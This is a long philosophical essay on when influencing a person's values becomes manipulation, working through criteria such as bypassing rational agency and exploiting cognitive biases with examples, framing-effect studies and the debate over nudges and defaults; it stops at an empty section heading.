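# When influence on a person's values becomes manipulation

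## What it is to influence someone's values, and what a criterion has to do

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that most of us find objectionable even when it involves no force. It matters most, perhaps, when it influences what a person cares about. People change one another's values all the time. Parents teach children to share, teachers pass on a love of books, therapists help clients care less about a father's approval, and advertisers attach status to cars. Many people now also take personal advice from AI systems. Some of the resulting changes look like ordinary growing up, while others look like something done to a person without their knowledge. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference.

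The philosophical study of manipulation is young. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first English record of the word, in the sense of psychologically steering other people, to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Medical ethicists took it up early, because most of them think that a patient manipulated by a doctor has not validly consented. Interest grew again in the 2000s, when Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Much of this literature is therefore about single choices, such as whether to have an operation or what to eat in a cafeteria.

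### Values and changes of value

A value is a lasting, relatively general concern that a person uses to judge options and guide choices, such as honesty, but not a passing desire like wanting a coffee. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist with one of the main theories of values, writes that, among other features, they reach beyond specific actions and situations and serve as standards.

Value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, and several other things resemble it. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay from a series on AI and human values, describes someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because they think it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it but like chocolates as much as before, so only a belief has changed. Moods can also change while values stay the same. A devoted father who has not slept may have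 no patience with his children all day, but he still cares about them. A single choice is weak evidence of a change in values, since a person with a gun to their head may act against everything they value. Even a sincere shift can be too brief to count. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who fell in with others' attitudes and values typically drifted back within about three days.

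For the real thing Ammann distinguishes replacement, development and refinement. Anna eats meat, comes to think that animals matter morally, and stops. Bob goes on valuing courage and comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Anna's case shows how thin the line between value and belief can be. If she always cared about pain and has just learned that pigs feel it, only her beliefs have changed. If she knew all about pigs and their suffering begins to weigh with her, her values have. (The researchers behind *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, make a similar cut: they do not count it as distortion when a corrected fact leads someone to adjust their values.)

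Schwartz calls values beliefs, though beliefs tied to feeling. They still differ from a belief such as that the box holds chocolates, because believing that kindness matters is believing something about what is worth wanting.

A more radical objection is that basic values never change. If Garry comes to love poetry, perhaps he only ever valued pleasure and has found a new way to get it. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed fixed, and that such an explanation predicts nothing, since knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not tell us whether he will take to poetry or to jazz. This reply doesn't refute the objection, but it makes it hard to see what the fixed values would explain. The objection also matters little here. Even if Garry ultimately wants only pleasure, someone who tricked him into giving his life to gambling would have changed something that matters,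 and he would have grounds to complain.

### Between persuasion and force

Rational persuasion is influence by offering evidence and reasons that the target (the person being influenced) can assess. Coercion is influence by force, or by threats that leave the target no reasonable alternative. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and he has run out of arguments. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her trust in her own judgement so she relies on his, or make it clear that he will sulk if she refuses.

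The line between manipulation and coercion is a matter of degree. According to Harrison (2015) in *Manipulation*, a review of a collection of essays, the philosopher Allen Wood holds that coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, while manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. Irving's sulking fits this description of manipulation if Tonya has other friends, but less clearly if he is her only friend. Cohen adds that manipulation is also close to deception, because some manipulation is much more like lying than like force.

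Influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion isn't always manipulation. Cohen points out that smiling at a clerk and wearing a suit to a job interview are meant to influence others, offer them no argument, and are normally quite innocent. Tone of voice also influences people without offering an argument. "Go on, do as you said!" may be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the tone, so a rule against all non-rational influence would forbid nearly everything anyone says aloud.

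It is much less clear where innocent influence ends. Cohen's chapter begins with a list of the manipulations in an ordinary morning, including a cheerful smile for a grouchy landlord and clothes picked to impress possible collaborators. A few pages later, he gives the clerk and the interview suit as examples of what is usually not manipulation. He allows, no doubt rightly, that the description of the case makes a difference, but the examples are similar enough that nobody should expect a sharp boundary.

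Irving's tactics are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ordinary manipulation. Philosophers who write about free will also discuss global manipulation, in which a brain engineer, a god or a programme of indoctrination rewrites all or most of a person's mind, and they ask whether the victim is still free. Harrison reviewed a collection of essays whose editors doubted that this was manipulation at all and thought it closer to assault or invasion. Harrison disagreed, partly because these cases pose problems for theories of ordinary manipulation. For example, the controllers in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* might design people who know exactly what was done to them and approve of it.

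Most influence on values differs from both of these cases. Irving tries to influence one decision, and the brain engineer changes all of a person's values at once. A parent, a sect or an advertiser uses everyday means, over months or years, to change some of what a person cares about. An account designed for guilt trips or brain surgery may not fit this kind of influence.

### Three people who love jazz

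In the next essay of her series, Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored by it that he falls asleep at a concert, but a friend's enthusiasm makes him suspect that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively, goes to more concerts, and slowly comes to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches the videos a recommender system suggests, a great many of them about the joys of jazz, and within weeks is obsessed, buying books and going to concerts.

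All three now have the same value, and it is a harmless one. Yet most people will say that something went wrong with Elsa and not with Daniel. If so, the fault must lie in how she came by the value, because there is nothing wrong with loving jazz. This is a point about process as against content. Influence is legitimate, in this sense, when its way of working gives the target no ground for complaint, whatever values result. (Ammann's own account of the difference is that Daniel steered the change himself and could have stopped it at any time.)

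Finley's case is the hard one. Nobody drugged Finley or lied to them. But Finley had no inkling that jazz might be worth the effort, the company that runs the system had commercial reasons to hold Finley's attention, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. That seems right, and it suggests that legitimacy comes in degrees.

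Ammann keeps the content the same across the jazz cases so that the process stands out, but this does not show that content is irrelevant. If Elsa's cult had taught her to despise her family, most of us would object to the content as well as the process. If Daniel had patiently taught himself cruelty, we would object to that too, without thinking that anyone had manipulated him.

### Why values are harder than beliefs

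We have an agreed standard for beliefs, which is truth. If a dealer tells a buyer that a car has new brakes and it doesn't, the buyer has a false belief, and will agree that it was false once a mechanic has checked the car. The philosopher Robert Noggle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. It is less clear when a value falls short. Suppose a student comes home from university caring more about equality and less about family loyalty. Her parents think her values have got worse, and her friends think they have improved. Anyone who calls the university's influence manipulative because the new values are bad is just taking the parents' side. Any account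 of manipulation that relies on trickery or error therefore has to explain what would make a value mistaken.

A change in someone's values also changes the standards by which they judge it. *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of people who are fairly indifferent to having a child and then value the child above almost everything once it arrives. Emigrants may change in the same way, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that their values move towards those of the society they have joined. Should we ask the person before the change or the person after it? The two may well disagree, because each will judge by the values they hold at the time. The buyer of the car, by contrast, can find out that he was wrong about the brakes and still judge cars by much the same standards.

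Ammann notes that on one standard theory of rational choice, a change in someone's basic values can only be undesirable or a failure of rationality. That would condemn Daniel as well as Elsa. The philosopher Agnes Callard defends people like Daniel, arguing that a person can rationally work towards a value they only dimly grasp so far. For example, people set out to appreciate fine food before they can taste what is good about it.

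Asking the person afterwards has an obvious weakness. If the cult is effective, it will make Elsa glad that she joined, just as it will make her love jazz. Anyone proposing a test based on endorsement therefore has to specify whose approval should count, and at what time.

### Manipulative, illegitimate, wrong

It is easy to confuse the question of what manipulation is with the question of when and why it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question, and shows that careless answers to them can forbid too much. If manipulation is all influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong whatever the consequences, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever permissible, and even wearing a suit to impress a job interviewer is wrong.

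Influence on someone's values can be illegitimate without being manipulation. A government that imprisons people until they give up their religion may eventually change what some of them value. The prisoners have good grounds for complaint, but they may not have been manipulated, since the threats were open and left them no way out. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation, which seems to leave room for changes that are neither permissible nor manipulative.

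Manipulation is also not always wrong on balance. In another version of the Irving story, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who must learn where it is before it goes off. If he tricks her into telling him, he has manipulated her, but few people would say he should have held back. They may still disagree about why the trick is justified. On one view, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, which means wrong in one respect that other considerations may outweigh. Irving then still wrongs Tonya to save many lives, and he should use an honest method if he has one. On another view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and Tonya's plan cancels it, so she has no complaint and Irving has no reason to look for an honest method.

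The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two. Sometimes the presumption fails altogether. For example, a footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has wronged nobody. Where the presumption holds, the wrong is real, but other considerations may outweigh it. This seems the most sensible position. It implies that a parent might be justified in manipulating a teenager out of admiring violent gangs, even though the teenager might still have a fair complaint about the method.

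In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wood argues that we shouldn't avoid all this by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Moral argument, he says, should identify objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons to condemn or approve, and a word like "manipulation" helps with that only if it refers to such facts. If it already means "wrong", then calling an advertisement manipulative condemns it without giving a reason. Most philosophers agree with him. His point still allows a definition to mention something like deception, which we have separate grounds for disliking.

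### What a criterion has to do

Five features turn up again and again as candidates for what makes influence on a person's values manipulative:

- Bypassing rational agency: the influence produces the value without engaging the target's capacity to reason about it.
- Exploiting cognitive biases: the influence works by way of some predictable error or weakness in how the target thinks.
- Deception: the influence works by giving the target false beliefs, or by hiding from them what the influencer is doing or why.
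- Lack of consent: the target has not agreed to the influence.
- Outcomes the person would not endorse: the target would not approve of the values that they end up with.

One test of such a feature is whether it is necessary, meaning that all manipulation has it. Being hidden isn't necessary, since a guilt trip is usually obvious to the person on the receiving end. Another test is whether the feature is sufficient, or whether innocent influence sometimes has it too. The interview suit shows that innocent influence can bypass a person's reasoning. Cohen cautions that social concepts are vague and that a definition with a few exceptions may still be a good one. But he is troubled that the exceptions come from everyday life and affect almost every part of the definitions he examines. A feature that fails as a definition may still help to explain why some manipulation is wrong. For example, manipulation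 can be wrong without harming anyone, but harm makes it worse.

Another test, easier to overlook, is whether we can apply the criterion without already knowing the answer. Cohen illustrates this with a pair of cases. David hopes to see a woman who will come to a party only if her friend Dina comes. He tells Dina, truthfully, that people who could help her career will be there. In one version Dina has asked him whether she should go, and Cohen sees no manipulation. In the other David seeks Dina out, knowing that she is attracted to him, and Cohen thinks that he manipulates her. David's advice is equally good in both versions, and his private reason for giving it is the same. Cohen is testing a definition by the philosopher Moti Gorin, which counts some good advice as manipulative because of the adviser's motives but does not mention who approached whom. To get the right result, the person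 applying it must already sense that this matters. Some of the words in the list above raise the same problem. If a preacher frightens his congregation, whether we say that he is "exploiting" their fear or helping them to take a real danger seriously may depend on whether we have already decided that he is manipulating them.

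## Bypassing rational agency

A natural complaint about a preacher who frightens people into caring about their souls is that he bypasses their judgement instead of appealing to it. People make the same complaint about hypnosis, brainwashing and much advertising. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, thinks that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. The first of the five criteria applies the bypassing part of this view to values.

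Gorin uses "rational capacities" to mean a person's ability to revise beliefs by ordinary logic, to judge options by their beliefs and values, to adjust those beliefs and values when they learn something new, and to act on their conclusions. The ability to adjust one's values matters most here. A person who has it can consider the reasons for a new ideal and then accept or reject it.

### The argument and its gap

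The argument for the criterion starts from the claim that rational persuasion respects a person because it engages their reasoning. Manipulation is the contrary of rational persuasion, so it must bypass the person's reasoning.

The premise about respect comes from Kant. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) presents the Kantian objection that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. Rational persuasion doesn't do this, because the listener can find fault with an argument. If Daniel's friend tells him there is more going on in the bass line than he has noticed, Daniel can listen and decide that there isn't. But giving people reasons is not always respectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome.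 The premise is true, at best, of rational persuasion offered in good faith and at a suitable time.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. If manipulation is the contrary of rational persuasion, it must lack something that rational persuasion has, but that need not be the target's reasoning. A dealer who lies about a car's brakes wants the buyer to reason clearly from a false premise. The buyer still reasons, but he lacks an honest reason. Gorin suspects that people reach the conclusion partly because they regard manipulation as a vice and rational persuasion as a model of good behaviour, and so assume that nobody can do both at once. He thinks that people can and do.

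### When no deliberation takes place

"Bypassing" has a strict and a loose reading. On the strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it works without any deliberation by the target. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising, which probably work far less well than the examples assume. If a message that cinema audiences couldn't consciously see made them want a cola, they would have no chance to think about the message, and nearly everyone would call that manipulation.

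The philosopher Eric Cave adds unconscious motives to the list. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which they consciously favour, from motives that move them without their awareness, and he calls working on the unconscious motives "motive manipulation". Suppose a sect leader notices that a recruit is unknowingly looking for a substitute for her dead father, and he plays that part until she is devoted to the sect. Her devotion then rests on a motive she has never had a chance to examine. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

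He is right to avoid the strict reading, because it leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. None of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya would count. To feel guilty, Tonya has to understand that Irving is hurt, believe that she is the cause, and weigh this against what she wanted to do. Flattery also requires some thought from its target. *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an earlier working paper by Gorin, describes an employee, Carlos, who has had a worrying performance review. At the office party he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution was brilliant. He believes it, but would have said it even if he didn't. The remark helps Carlos only if Lucinda understands it and draws some conclusion about him.

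It is also unclear whether strict bypassing is always manipulative. In the same paper, Gorin imagines putting on upbeat music because he finds it funny when a friend taps her foot. Her reasoning plays no part in the tapping, and he thinks whether he is manipulating her depends on the details. Values raise a further difficulty, because children acquire many of theirs before they can reason about them, and in most cases nobody has wronged the children.

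Some philosophers require only that the influence escape the target's conscious attention. This makes bypassing a form of hidden influence, which is a separate criterion, and it still doesn't cover the teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

### When any non-rational input counts

On the loose reading, a person can deliberate and still be manipulated, because the manipulation can influence the deliberation itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This description fits influence on values well, because people can pervert the way someone forms a preference without aiming at any particular decision. If all non-rational influence perverts in this sense, the description also covers the cases that the strict reading misses. In one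 of Gorin's examples, officials who want more power frighten the public through a compliant press before they put forward a security bill. The citizens do think about the bill, but frightened people tend to give safety too much weight.

However, Raz's verb, "perverts", already implies that something has gone wrong. To apply his formula, we must first know which ways of forming a preference are perverted, and "all the non-rational ones" is too broad an answer. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may put a smoker off smoking without telling him anything he doesn't already know. If all non-rational influence were manipulation, the health ministry would have manipulated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, says that such pictures are not obviously manipulative.

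Moral persuasion is a more serious problem, because so much of it consists of asking people to imagine things. A father whose son has taken another child's bicycle asks him how he would like it if someone did that to him. The boy already knows that the other child is upset, and his father wants him to feel what that is like. Such appeals to the Golden Rule are one of the main ways people come to care about others, and it is hard to believe that all of them are manipulative. Suppose that Anna gave up meat because of a film about a slaughterhouse, although it taught her no new facts. On the loose reading, the director manipulated her. Some people would accept that, but they would then have to say the same about a friend who asked her to picture the same scene, and about many novels.

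If we classify all these cases as harmless manipulation, we still have to explain what makes other manipulation harmful, which is the question we started with.

A better answer is that emotions can be part of reasoning. Cigarettes are dangerous, so a smoker who is frightened by the photograph may understand his situation better than before. The officials promoting the security bill want people to feel more fear than the threat deserves. On this wider view of reason, an appeal to emotion bypasses reasoning only if the emotion does not fit the facts.

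Counting only apt emotions as reasoning gets the examples right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we must then work out which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to what we hoped the idea of bypassing would tell us. The objection is more damaging for some emotions than for others. Doctors can measure how dangerous cigarettes are, so we can say roughly how much fear is too much without a view about manipulation. How much pity a pig deserves depends on how much pigs matter, and Anna and a friend who still eats meat disagree about that. He will say that the film played on her feelings, and she will say that it helped her see how much pigs matter. Telling them that only apt emotions count as reasoning doesn't settle their disagreement.

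### The politician who quotes scripture

Gorin argues against the bypassing account of manipulation with the case of Jones, who is running for president of the United States and cannot win without religious conservatives' support. Jones is very sceptical about the existence of God and the truth of scripture, but he quotes scripture at his rallies, and some people vote for him because of it. Gorin says it is plausible that Jones has manipulated them.

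But the plan works only because the voters reason. They hear the verses, infer that Jones is like them, and conclude, reasonably given their values, that they should vote for him. If he thought they couldn't draw these inferences, he would have no reason to quote the verses.

Jones seems to manipulate the audience by pretending to share their religious convictions. An unbeliever who did not pretend could honestly tell them that their own scripture asks them to care for refugees, and this would look like taking their convictions seriously. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea's *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) separates manipulative from non-manipulative influence by two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, and Jones seems to fail at least the second. A defender of the bypassing criterion could therefore say that the trouble with Jones is deception. That is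 probably right, but it concedes Gorin's point that manipulation can make full use of the target's reasoning.

The example is about votes, but we can adapt it to values. Suppose a woman who had never given much thought to thrift comes to value it because Jones, whom she takes for a fellow believer, keeps telling her that it is a virtue. She has thought and prayed about it, and she had some reason to trust Jones. She would still have a complaint if she found out what he was doing.

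### Responding worse to reasons

Several philosophers keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but drop the idea that it bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three such accounts. In 2015 Jason Hanna suggested that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. In 2018 Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In 2025 Massimo Renzo wrote that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

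These accounts deal well with the difficult cases above. The photograph of the lung improves the smoker's deliberation by helping him take seriously something he already knew. Jones's voters mistake his quotations for evidence that he shares their faith. Renzo's point about acting for the wrong reason is especially useful for values. If a mother gets her son to value honesty by telling him that liars' teeth fall out, he has good reason to value it, but the reason he values it is nonsense. Renzo adds that manipulators leave the target's capacity to reason intact because they need it. He thinks that using this capacity for their own ends is a special way of using a person as a means.

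Gorin's working paper gives the clearest idea of what it is to track reasons. If you are honestly trying to persuade a friend and notice a hole in your argument, you will normally stop, even if your friend hasn't seen the hole and is about to agree. A manipulator has no motive to stop, because he wanted the agreement and the argument was only a means of getting it. Something similar is true of values. A good music teacher would be a little disappointed to learn that her pupils loved Bach only because they had a crush on her, whereas a shampoo company would be pleased to learn that its customers loved its shampoo only because they had a crush on its spokesman.

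On this account, even good arguments can be manipulative. In another of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her only sound arguments and sensible advice to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin says that if she reads his journal a year later, she can reasonably conclude that he was manipulating her for the whole two months, even though she reasoned well and all the reasons he gave her were good.

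She would certainly feel used. But her complaint seems to be about the man's plan and his hiding it, since nothing went wrong in her own thinking. Hanna's account requires the target's deliberation to get worse, so it is hard to see how he manipulated her on that account. Renzo could perhaps reply that the man did mean her to go wrong in the end. To count the advice itself as manipulative, we have to look mainly at the adviser, and damage to the target's reasoning no longer explains much of the verdict.

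### Which reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that accounts of this kind need to specify which reasons manipulators interfere with, since there are many sorts of reasons, objective and subjective, moral and prudential.

One of Gorin's examples shows why it matters whether a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes. After long reflection, Jacques has become convinced that life without God would be meaningless and that he would then have no reason to go on living, but he believes in God, so he goes on. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Judged by his own beliefs and values, Jacques reasoned well, and James only supplied him with arguments. Many people will still feel that Jacques had reason to live and that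 James took advantage of his failure to see it. James did not interfere with Jacques's response to his reasons if only those given by his own attitudes count, but he probably did if Jacques's reasons include ones he failed to recognise.

Both answers are awkward when the influence is on values. If people's reasons depend on what they already care about, Daniel had a reason to find out whether he was missing something in jazz, but little reason to love it until he already loved it. On this view, influence that gives someone a wholly new concern will tend to look as if it doesn't track their reasons, even if it consists of a friend's patient enthusiasm. If reasons are objective, we would have to settle whether the student's parents or her friends are right about equality before we could say whether her university had manipulated her.

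Another possibility is to judge influence by the influencer's own standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains the attraction of this idea, which comes from Robert Noggle's 1996 paper. Whether someone is lying depends on what they themselves believe is true, and whether someone is manipulating would likewise depend on what they think the target ought to believe, want or feel. Nobody would then have to say what the objective standards are. But on this view, no sincere fanatic would count as a manipulator. If the leaders of Elsa's cult sincerely believe that nothing in life matters as much as jazz, then by their own standards they are helping her, even when they use drugs to do it. Gorin makes the related objection that people often manipulate others into doing what they sincerely believe those others have good reason to do.

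For values, the most workable approach is probably to look at procedure, meaning how the influence affected the person's ability to judge the new value. Could they still listen to objections, notice when the value clashed with others they held, and change their mind? We can say that Daniel could, and that Elsa presumably could not, without taking any view about jazz or equality.

This doesn't cover everything, since Jacques kept all these abilities to the end. It also leaves some cases of omission unclear. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) uses the term "rational manipulation" for arguing for something one justifiably believes while deliberately leaving out a true piece of information for fear that it would mislead. For example, a doctor might not tell a nervous patient about an alarming but irrelevant statistic. The patient is then more likely to end up with a true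 belief, but he has less chance to judge for himself. Whether he responds better or worse to his reasons again depends on which reasons we mean.

### Values installed overnight

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a case that fits the strict reading exactly. As Gorin retells it, Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists, who find out what drives her. They then use sophisticated brainwashing to give her the mental states of a highly motivated scholar and erase any values and preferences that had been holding her back. Mele compares Beth with a hardworking colleague who has the same values but acquired them in the ordinary way.

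The next morning Beth sits down at her desk, thinks clearly, and acts on what she values. Her mind is now like her colleague's in every respect that seems to matter. Mele holds that the colleague is autonomous in her devotion to work and that Beth is not. Since the two women differ only in their pasts, he concludes that a value's history matters, as well as how it fits with the rest of a person's mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* takes up a later pair of his cases, in which Chuck and Sweet Sally each kill someone. They have similar values and motives at the time, and perhaps similar abilities to recognise and respond to reasons, but manipulators gave Sally her values. Many people will judge that Chuck is morally responsible for what he did and that Sally is not.

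Harry Frankfurt's theory implies otherwise. According to *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018), Frankfurt thought that free will depends only on a person's psychological structure at the time of action. Roughly, people are free when they are moved by desires that they want to be moved by. A smoker who wishes he had no desire to smoke is not free in this sense, but a contented smoker is. If the psychologists had given Beth only an urge to work, she might have resented it. But if they also gave her the wish to be a hardworking person, her desires fit together, and she is free on Frankfurt's view.

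Mele's side thinks this shows what is wrong with Frankfurt's theory. Some defenders of theories like Frankfurt's accept the result, which *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) calls the hard-line reply. They hold that manipulated people who meet all the conditions for freedom are free and responsible, just like people shaped by impersonal causes. This view has some plausibility, because nobody chooses the family or the temperament that their earliest values come from, and we do not usually conclude that these values are not their own. People who take the soft line look for some difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. The paper takes the soft line and argues that victims of direct manipulation act neither freely nor intentionally. That is easier to believe of a person whose every thought an engineer controls than of Beth, whom the psychologists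 leave alone after one night.

John Christman tries to account for both history and structure. In his view, as Gorin's working paper reports it, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. They must also have been minimally rational, free of self-deception, and able to reflect on themselves without inhibition. Beth's new desires fail this test because brainwashing inhibits self-reflection. Gorin objects that whether people resist a new desire depends on their existing attitudes, which someone may have tampered with first. He adds that the self-reflection condition excludes brainwashing but not slower methods, such as limiting the options a person sees. This matters because real influence on values usually takes months or years and seldom involves direct tampering with the brain. Earlier steps may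 lead the person not to resist later ones.

We can decide whether the dean manipulated Beth without settling much of this dispute. Mele and Frankfurt disagree about whether she acts autonomously after the brainwashing, but whether the dean wronged her depends on what he did the night before. Even a follower of Frankfurt can say that Beth is now a free and hardworking scholar and that the dean had no right to make her one. She had values of her own, and he removed them without giving her any chance to defend them. If a stroke had changed her in the same way, we might have the same doubts about whether her new values were really hers, but nobody would have wronged her.

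## Exploiting cognitive biases and other weaknesses

According to the second criterion, influence on a person's values is manipulative if it works through a cognitive bias or some other weakness in how the person thinks. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose in a way that departs from some standard of good reasoning. One example is the framing effect, which *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes as a tendency to base judgements on how information is presented. Most people who want to influence others can't rewrite their minds, as the dean's psychologists could with Beth, but they can exploit the predictable ways in which people's thinking goes wrong.

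A surgeon whose patient is deciding whether to have an operation can tell him that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Both sentences report the same fact, but the one about survival sounds more reassuring. She triggers this bias without meaning to if she talks about survival because her textbook does, but she exploits it if she chooses that wording because she expects it to help her get his consent. She could also correct for the bias, perhaps by giving him both figures.

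Whether she succeeds also depends on the patient. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, distinguishes a feature of the surroundings that enables a person to decide by a rule of thumb from the moment when something triggers the person's disposition to use that rule, and from the action that may or may not follow. The patient might feel reassured by "90%", notice why, and refuse the operation anyway.

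### How much a frame can do

McNeil et al. (1982) gave three groups of people information about surgery and radiation therapy. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the researchers described the results as chances of living rather than chances of dying.

Later reviews report less uniform results. Psychologists often measure such effects by d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found a d of 0.50 where each group saw only one wording. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced it to 0.22. At that size, a random person who saw the favourable wording would give a more favourable answer than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50%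 if the wording had no effect.

Frames seem to affect some choices more than others. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) examines the idea that people decide by asking themselves questions in a certain order, and that a frame changes which question comes first. In the studies it pooled, the frame's effect on choice was 0.92, but it fell to 0.39 when experimenters manipulated the order of the questions. If the theory is right, a surgeon who says "90% survive" influences a patient partly by getting him to think about survival before death, and could weaken the effect by asking him to begin with his worries.

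For medical information the effect may be tiny. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* compares positive and negative wording across 11 studies and finds little or no difference in people's willingness to adopt a treatment or other intervention (0.07 on a similar scale), though it rates the evidence as low in certainty. So philosophers who use the surgeon as their standard example may be overestimating her power. That affects how much harm she can do, but it matters less to whether she is trying to manipulate her patient, just as someone can lie without being believed.

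### Some frame is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging argue that some influence is inevitable, so choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative, and one may as well choose a helpful one. A surgeon, for example, has to describe the risk of an operation somehow. Patients are more willing to have the operation if she tells them how many people survive it than if she tells them how many die, and if she gives both figures, she has to say one of them first. Similarly, a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level.

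The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with a story about a man riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He sees a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps him off the train just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but the rival can still complain about this bump, because the man did it on purpose to make him late.

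This refutes the defence as it stands. But the surgeon has less choice than the commuter, who could have kept still. She has no neutral sentence available, and once she knows about framing she cannot choose her words unaware of their effect. She can still control her reason for choosing them. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes a study by the political scientist James Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when people were told both that the safe option would save 200 people and that 400 would die. Giving both figures may not always work so well. Still, a surgeon who does so has a reason for her wording that would be just as good if she hoped the patient would refuse, whereas the commuter had no such reason for bumping his rival.

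The defence does work against a cruder version of the criterion, under which any influence through a bias is manipulative, even if unintended, because nobody could then describe an operation to a patient without manipulating them.

### Defaults as advice

The philosopher Neil Levy has a more ambitious defence. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he denies that good nudges exploit irrationality and argues that they give people reasons. His best examples are defaults. A default is the option people get if they do nothing, such as enrolment in a pension plan for every new employee who doesn't opt out. Defaults are probably the most powerful nudges. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* cites two systematic reviews that found larger effects for them than for any other type. Levy thinks that people often treat a default as an implicit recommendation, and that it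 is rational to follow recommendations, especially when they are tired or know little about the subject.

In one of Levy's cases, researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether they would order a scan, and 54% said yes. They told another group that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that it had not yet taken place, and only 29% cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, reasoning that only the clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is itself evidence. Similarly, he argues that voters who favour the name at the top of the ballot are responding to what looks like a recommendation, and that they go wrong only because ballots usually list candidates alphabetically or by lot.

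This makes the surgeon look better. If she thinks the operation is a good idea, "90% survive" may be a gentle way of saying so, and her patient may be wise to take the hint. (She could also just tell him what she recommends, which would be easier to question.)

But people also stick with defaults for other reasons. *Beyond Standard Defaults* mentions the effort of changing and the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains. Someone who stays on a donor register because the form is tedious, for example, is not following advice. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, examine three common explanations of why more people become donors when donation is the default. They argue that a default may give people what they themselves want under only two of these explanations.

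Some advice is insincere. Suppose an airline ticks the box for travel insurance on its booking page, and would tick it even if the insurance were worthless. A customer who leaves the box ticked because she takes it for a recommendation may be reasoning well. Levy accepts that bad defaults undermine autonomy, and compares them to lies. Parmer has the same worry about designers, who can rely on people's good reasoning to nudge them toward the designers' own ends. If Levy is right about how defaults work, the customer should complain that the airline gave her false advice, not that it exploited a bias.

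Levy's defence is also better suited to choices than to values. An employee who already cares about providing for her old age can learn from a recommendation how to do it, but it is harder to see how a ticked box could give her a reason to care. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein discusses a city that makes clean energy the default but lets customers opt out to save money. A resident might reasonably infer that the city thinks clean energy is worth paying for, but she would need further reasons to agree.

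### Guilt, nagging and other weaknesses

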